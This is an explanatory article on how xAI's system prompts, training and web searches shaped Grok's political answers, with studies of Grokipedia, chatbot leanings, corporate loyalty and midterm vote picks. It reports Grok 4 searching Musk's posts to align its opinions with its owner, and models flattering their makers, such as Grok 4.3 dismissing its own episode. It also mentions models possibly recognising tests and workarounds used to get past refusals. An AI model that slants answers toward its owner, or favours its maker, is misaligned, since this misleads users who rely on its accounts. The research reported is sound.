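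Grok 4 launched with its own prompt, which still allowed "politically incorrect" statements although xAI had just removed that permission for Grok 3, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that on 11 July xAI also instructed the public bot to be more independent and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media".

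By then users had noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's posts when they asked for its opinion on a contentious subject. Simon Willison, the programmer who had spotted the gap in the published prompts, asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and it ran a search restricted to Musk's posts. Other users saw it do the same for abortion and immigration. It did not look up Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango. Nor did it do so when asked whom "one" should support in the conflict, and that question produced a longer answer with a range of sources.

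The published prompt did not instruct Grok to search for Musk's views. Willison guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so used his views as a guide to its own. On 15 July, xAI confirmed that this was roughly what was happening. An owner's opinions can therefore influence a chatbot's answers without an explicit instruction, particularly if the owner posts often on a network the chatbot can search. For the question about political violence, such a search could have found Musk's reply calling Grok's answer "objectively false".

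xAI first added a comment to the prompt saying that copying the developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". On 15 July it added a line requiring answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Reports disagree about the rest of that day's version. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* found the "politically incorrect" line in the published text, and The Decoder also says that xAI brought it back. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* says that xAI took it out. Since the company kept separate prompts for different versions of Grok, the reports may describe different files. They agree that the line about media bias stayed, or at least none of them mentions its removal.

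### The New York Times analysis

In September 2025 the Times published "How Elon Musk is Remaking Grok in His Image", an analysis of thousands of Grok's answers. WBUR (2025) interviewed one of its reporters, Kate Conger. The reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They tested one past version of xAI's system prompts at a time and compared the answers.

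They also tried the question from the June thread. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to choose, saying it could not answer "without neutral statistics". Under the prompt of 6 July, it answered that "data and analysis suggest the left has been associated with more violent incidents" since 2016. The main counts of attacks and deaths show the opposite. The new answer hedged with "suggest", as had the answer that annoyed Musk. The edit changed which side Grok named but did not make Grok more cautious.

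Across the 41 questions, the answers moved less uniformly. FlowingData quotes the Times' finding that by 11 July more than half had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. That means at least 21 answers moved right and about 14 moved left. If each of these answers had been equally likely to move either way, a 21 to 14 split, or one further to the right, would occur about 15 percent of the time. The tally alone is therefore only modest evidence of a general move to the right.

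The order of events is better evidence. Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that answers had become steadily more conservative since May, swung clearly to the left just after the 8 July posts, when xAI withdrew instructions, and swung back within days. Under the 8 July version, Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders. Under the 11 July version, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said that science recognised two. According to The Decoder's chronology, the 11 July version did not contain the "politically incorrect" line, which returned on the 15th, so instructions to be independent and distrust the mainstream media were apparently enough to move Grok to the right. The 6 July prompt contained both those instructions and the "politically incorrect" line, so nobody can separate their effects on the violence question.

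The Times also put the questions to the version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which has no xAI prompt. Its answers were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This comparison is the most informative in the analysis because it shows that the slant came from text xAI wrote and could quickly delete.

The third of answers that moved left is hard to reconcile with the idea that Musk could simply make Grok share his opinions. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) quotes Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University whom the Times interviewed, as saying that Grok is "not that easy to control" and that it criticises Musk every day. A prompt that asks for independence and scepticism of authority can move a model's answers left or right, depending on which authority the question suggests.

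### What the test leaves open

The design isolates the effect of the prompt well, since the reporters could keep the question the same and change only the instructions. It is much less effective at reproducing what people on X saw. The clearest evidence is the May prompt, which led Grok to avoid the question in the test. On 17 June the live @grok, presumably under much the same prompt, answered it, naming the right and listing sources.

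Web search is one likely reason. The live bot could look up posts and news articles, and if the reporters ran the model without search, its statement that it lacked "neutral statistics" was close to literally true. Chance is another likely reason, because a language model picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a ranking on the next. The summaries of the analysis include one quoted answer for each version, but not how often Grok repeated it. The live bot also had the rest of the thread as input, including a post about "the violent Democrat Party", and xAI may have altered the prompt between 16 May and 17 June.

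The test therefore recorded a change from no answer to "the left". @grok's public replies plausibly changed from "the right" to "the left", which is the change relevant to the June thread, but this is an inference. The test also did not measure retraining, because adding old prompts to a current model cannot recover an older model's weights. It also can't reproduce instructions that xAI never published.

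Musk is linked more directly to some of the changes to Grok than to others. When Grok called misinformation the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called this an "idiotic response" and promised to fix it by morning. The next day Grok's answer was low fertility rates, one of his favourite causes. On 12 July he wrote that he had "spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt", so he was working on the instructions himself. The evidence that he ordered the lines added on 6 July is circumstantial. He complained about "legacy media" on 17 June, and 19 days later xAI instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased. On 8 July, Quiroz-Gutierrez still thought it unclear whether Musk was driving the changes, and none of the later reports names the person who wrote the line about media bias.

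## Later tests of Grok and the dispute over owners' influence

Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts were easy to reproduce. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reports seeing one on the first attempt. The question, about Israel and the Palestinians, required a one-word answer, and Willison acknowledged that it was an "obvious gotcha question". Many later tests of Grok's politics also force a choice or allow only a very short answer. These tests can reveal a leaning that doesn't show in ordinary use, but they are weak evidence of how often users would encounter it.

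xAI explained that Grok 4 was trying "to align itself with the company" (reprinted in Willison, 2025). The line xAI added to the system prompt could stop the searches but not remove the underlying tendency, which came from training. xAI evidently knew this, because two days earlier it had said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works" (The Decoder, 2025).

### Grokipedia

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. It is the nearest public counterpart to the corrected body of knowledge that Musk had promised in June, though it is not a training corpus. Musk had called Wikipedia "an extension of legacy media propaganda", much the same charge he made against Grok's answer on political violence. Grokipedia's text can still reach other models. AI systems cited it about 356,000 times up to March 2026, according to a count cited by Koch and Posztos (2026)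 in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*.

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 people who had served in governments around the world. Four language models, including Grok, rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against its subject) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). They rated 39 percent of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7 percent of Wikipedia's. All four models' ratings showed more bias in Grokipedia, but the gap was smallest in Grok's ratings, at 0.04 of a point, compared with 0.24 in those of Anthropic's Claude.

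The judges used a definition of neutrality modelled on Wikipedia's own policy, which might have biased the result. When the researchers repeated the test without the definition on 100 pairs of articles, 86 percent of the ratings stayed the same. More seriously, the researchers did not compare the ratings with human ones, and the judges varied widely in strictness. Claude rated 25 percent of articles as neutral, and DeepSeek 87 percent.

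The audit also matched each politician to expert scores of their party's positions. Grokipedia portrayed politicians of the economic right more favourably, by 0.22 of a point for each standard deviation, and supporters of gay and transgender equality less favourably, by about 0.10. Wikipedia portrayed those supporters more favourably, by 0.08. Ideology explained 22 percent of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6 percent in Wikipedia's.

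Koch and Posztos considered whether such differences come from favouritism towards a party, a general amplification of ideology, or Musk's own politics. They used a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a sentence's author is to support conservatives or liberals. For example, Wikipedia reports that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed an abortion ban. Grokipedia's version opens with "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the estimated probability that the author supports conservatives rises from almost zero to almost one.

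In February 2026, 89 percent of 572 Republican biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. For 590 Democrats the figure was 53 percent, and the average shift was practically zero. This looks like party favouritism, but the researchers then compared the shifts with scores based on politicians' votes in Congress, on which negative numbers are liberal and positive ones conservative. For 1,022 politicians in November, the relationship was

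$$\text{shift to the right} = 0.067 + 0.227 \times \text{ideology score}$$

The shift is zero at a score of about −0.3. Politicians more liberal than that move left on Grokipedia, and everyone else moves right, including moderate Democrats. The average shift among Democrats is near zero because these opposite movements cancel out. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the spectrum and does not favour a party. That fairly describes the slope, but the intercept of 0.067 means that a politician in the exact middle of the scale also moves right.

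To test for Musk's influence, the researchers compared 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 with 31 Republicans in similarly contested races. The difference between the groups was 0.016, well within the margin of error. This rules out a large bonus for Musk's preferred candidates, but his views could still have influenced the encyclopedia as a whole, since that would affect both groups alike.

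The two studies agree that a politician's ideology affects their treatment in Grokipedia more than in Wikipedia, but they agree less about the direction of the effect. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters, which should flatter liberals as much as conservatives. The audit found flattery on average, but less for social liberals. The classifier also can't distinguish an author who takes a side from one who only describes a politician's positions, so some of the stretching may only reflect fuller descriptions of those positions.

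### Tests of political leaning

Musk's general complaint that Grok leaned left was better supported than his objection to its answer on violence. Researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the questions, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, written by one of the researchers, reports that people judged Grok the most left-wing. The study covered models released by late summer 2025.

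That November, Anthropic published a different kind of test, which gave models paired requests, one from a left-wing perspective and one from the right, and graded whether they treated the two alike. Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* gives Grok 4 a score of 96 percent, between Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97 and GPT-5's 89. This is compatible with the Stanford result, because a chatbot can write an equally good essay for either side and still pick the left's position when asked for a recommendation. A writer for the conservative site PJ Media (2025) got such an answer the same month, when Grok said it would mark "yes" on Proposition 50, a redistricting measure that Democrats backed in California.

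By March 2026 Musk was advertising a change in Grok, posting that "Grok 4.20 is BASED", slang for unapologetically opposed to progressive opinion (Miller 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). The Washington Post tested the next version, Grok 4.3, in June. The newspaper put questions from the Stanford and Dartmouth study to six models through the API, with a limit of 30 words per answer, and a reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both (Schaul 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Mediaite reported the figures in *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

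| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

OpenAI's single right-only answer makes up 3 percent of its total, so there were about 30 questions. Grok therefore gave roughly 12 left-only answers and 10 right-only ones, and a difference of two is weak evidence that Grok leans left. Mediaite ranked Grok with Gemini as "by far the most balanced", which is true of Grok's answers taken together. But nearly three quarters of them gave one side only, so a user who asks a single question will probably get a one-sided answer.

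Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context, and OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. The 30-word limit probably pushed models towards giving a single side, but Gemini nearly always gave both sides under the same limit.

The result also bears on whether xAI changed the model or only its instructions. In the New York Times's 2025 analysis, Grok answered much like ChatGPT when run without xAI's prompt. In the Post's test, which also left out xAI's app prompt, Grok gave about ten times as many right-only answers as OpenAI's model. The comparison is rough because the questions and scoring differed, but it suggests that by mid-2026 some of the difference between Grok and OpenAI's model came from the model itself.

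The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* notes that Grok gave only the right-leaning position on transgender rights, which matches Musk's, and infers that someone deliberately intervened on that topic. This is possible, but a match on one subject could also come from training on text in which that opinion is common.

### Stories about the companies themselves

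An owner may care more about the company's reputation than about taxes or abortion. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models are lenient towards their makers. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts, and had other models score how favourable each answer was. They registered the method in advance, which prevented them from choosing a flattering analysis afterwards.

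The difficulty is that some models are kinder to everybody and some stories are worse than others. The researchers therefore fitted

$$Y = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_k + \nu_t + \theta_c\,\chi + \epsilon$$

$Y$ is the favourability of one answer and $\mu$ is the overall average. The next four terms allow for the model, the story, the judge and the prompt, and $\epsilon$ is what remains unexplained. $\chi$ is ½ if the story concerns the model's own maker and −½ if it doesn't, so $\theta_c$ measures how much more favourable the answers of company $c$'s models are to $c$ than to others. A $\theta_c$ of 1 would mean complete praise for the maker and complete condemnation of everyone else.

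xAI's models had the largest value, 0.148, followed by DeepSeek's at 0.082, Anthropic's at 0.047 and OpenAI's at 0.036. The study found no such effect for Google, Meta or Alibaba. One of the stories was a blog post about Grok consulting Musk's posts before answering on Israel and Gaza. Asked how a reader should change their behaviour towards xAI as a result, Grok 4.3 replied, "No changes needed", and called the episode "a transient reasoning quirk" that xAI had fixed. Finke and Casper picked this example because it was unusually favourable, so it does not represent a typical answer.

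The researchers can't say where the effect comes from. A company might train for it on purpose or produce it by accident, for instance by including its employees' writing in the training data. A model might also develop the tendency on its own, which is close to xAI's account of the July searches. At all four companies whose models showed the effect, the newest model showed it least. That could be real progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

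### The midterm elections

Before the November 2026 US midterms, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate to vote for in each of 479 races. Convovo told the models in the prompt not to hedge, let them search the web, and asked about each race three times through the API. Grok chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT chose the Democrat in 97 percent.

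Those percentages leave out refusals and votes for minor candidates. The Taiwanese news site Yam News (2026) calculated the totals from Convovo's public data, which included 1,437 answers from each model. Grok refused 375 times and chose a Republican 952 times, or 66 percent. GPT refused 313 times and chose a Democrat 1,082 times, or 75 percent. The split is still large, and local opinion didn't explain it. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, says GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

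Grok's searches brought up a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of answers, X in 41 percent and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent, along with nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied mainly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT sometimes looked up only the Democrat, while Grok was more likely to search for both candidates. Grok was more likely to recommend a Democrat when the Republican was involved in a scandal.

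Parikh then turned the search off and supplied the candidates' names and parties. In the full set of 479 races, Grok refused all three times in 441, while GPT did so in 43. In an earlier sample of 30 races, Grok made three choices, all Democrats, and GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights and that for Grok "it really is the search pattern". The conclusion about Grok goes a little too far, because the model writes its own search terms, so a preference in its weights could show up only when it has something to search for. This version of the test also changed both the search and the information about the candidates at the same time.

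OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface with a prompt "explicitly demanding a candidate recommendation", and that ChatGPT declines to tell people how to vote. There is good independent evidence for the second claim. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) had 160 Americans put questions to their own ChatGPT accounts in the last days of the campaign, and found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Grok's app also refused Convovo's question. Parikh later used simple workarounds to get both apps to answer, and their choices largely matched the earlier ones, so the preference is still there when the apps refuse to state it.

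Grok's sources looked different when it was not pressed to pick a winner. In *Inside AI’s election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models an open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for 18 days. Sixteen months after Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", it still relied most on The New York Times, a prime example of such media.

### The argument over owners

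Musk and his conservative supporters begin by claiming that rival chatbots lean left, and the evidence supports them on this. Sean Westwood, who directs the Dartmouth lab behind the study of perceived slant, told the Post that AI tools do not, on average, give a neutral picture of policy debates. Developers also cannot avoid shaping a model's answers, through training if not through the system prompt. The argument is that if OpenAI's choices produce a model that endorses single-payer health care, Musk may make different choices. Newspaper owners have always made such choices, and Gab, a right-wing social network, openly advertises its model Arya as "built with Christian values and conservative principles".

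Half of the answers that Gab's Arya gave in the Post's test were purely left-leaning, so such a declaration guarantees little. Pointing to bias in other chatbots also justifies less than supporters of that argument want. If other chatbots give only one side, the remedy is to give both, as Gemini does. Adding right-only answers to left-only ones balances the total but leaves the individual user no better informed. Donald Trump's executive order on AI doesn't allow owners to steer their chatbots' answers either, because it calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools".

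Finke and Casper argue against steering by comparing chatbots with internet providers and search engines, which people expect not to favour their owners' interests. They add that a human editor's bias is one among many, while a model's is identical in hundreds of millions of copies. Musk's position is especially awkward because xAI advertises Grok as "the truth-seeking AI assistant", while Bloomberg put his donations in support of Republicans in the 2026 midterms at more than $445 million. There is no evidence that the donations affected Grok's answers, but a newspaper whose owner donated on that scale would not normally claim to have no politics.

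The critics' case is weaker where it assumes that users take the answers as neutral. Westwood says that Democrats and Republicans alike distrust AI on politics and keep it "at arm's length from their votes", and Musk's intentions for Grok are well known on X. The risk is greater for people who don't know they are reading Grok. Ceren Budak, a University of Michigan professor who studies technology and polarisation, points out that AI-written text reaches people who never ask a chatbot about politics.

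Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher who worked on the study of perceived slant, says some questions have a known answer, like the speed of light, but on most political ones "you have to take the facts, and then you have to add your values". An owner is arguably free to choose those values, but that freedom doesn't extend to the facts, and the question Grok answered in June 2025 was largely factual, especially on deaths. Deciding whether a burnt shop counts as violence does involve values, but a chatbot can answer honestly by stating its definition and letting the reader disagree.

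### What publishing the prompts can settle

Budak told Schaul that companies should spell out the values behind their models so that people know what they are dealing with. Published system prompts partly do this. They let outsiders see when a prompt changed, test the old and new versions on the same question, and hold the company to the wording. The New York Times needed them to run its comparison.

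The published prompts cover only part of what shapes an answer. No published line told Grok 4 to look up Musk's posts. The prompts also don't show how the model was trained, and they may be incomplete. Convovo found that every request to Grok through the API carried about 1,240 tokens (the units of text a model processes) that the researchers had not written and could not read. These might be routine instructions for using search or political guidance, and only xAI can say which. The user's history also matters. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's test, ChatGPT's answers moved slightly towards the user's party when its memory was on.

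A model may not follow its developer's statement of intended behaviour. OpenAI's published specification forbids steering users through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", yet GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in four answers out of five. Outside testing can catch such failures, though Finke and Casper needed thousands of answers to measure a bias that no single conversation would reveal. They suggest that developers train models to declare a conflict of interest when they discuss the company that made them. Anthropic's models already did so in a small fraction of the answers.
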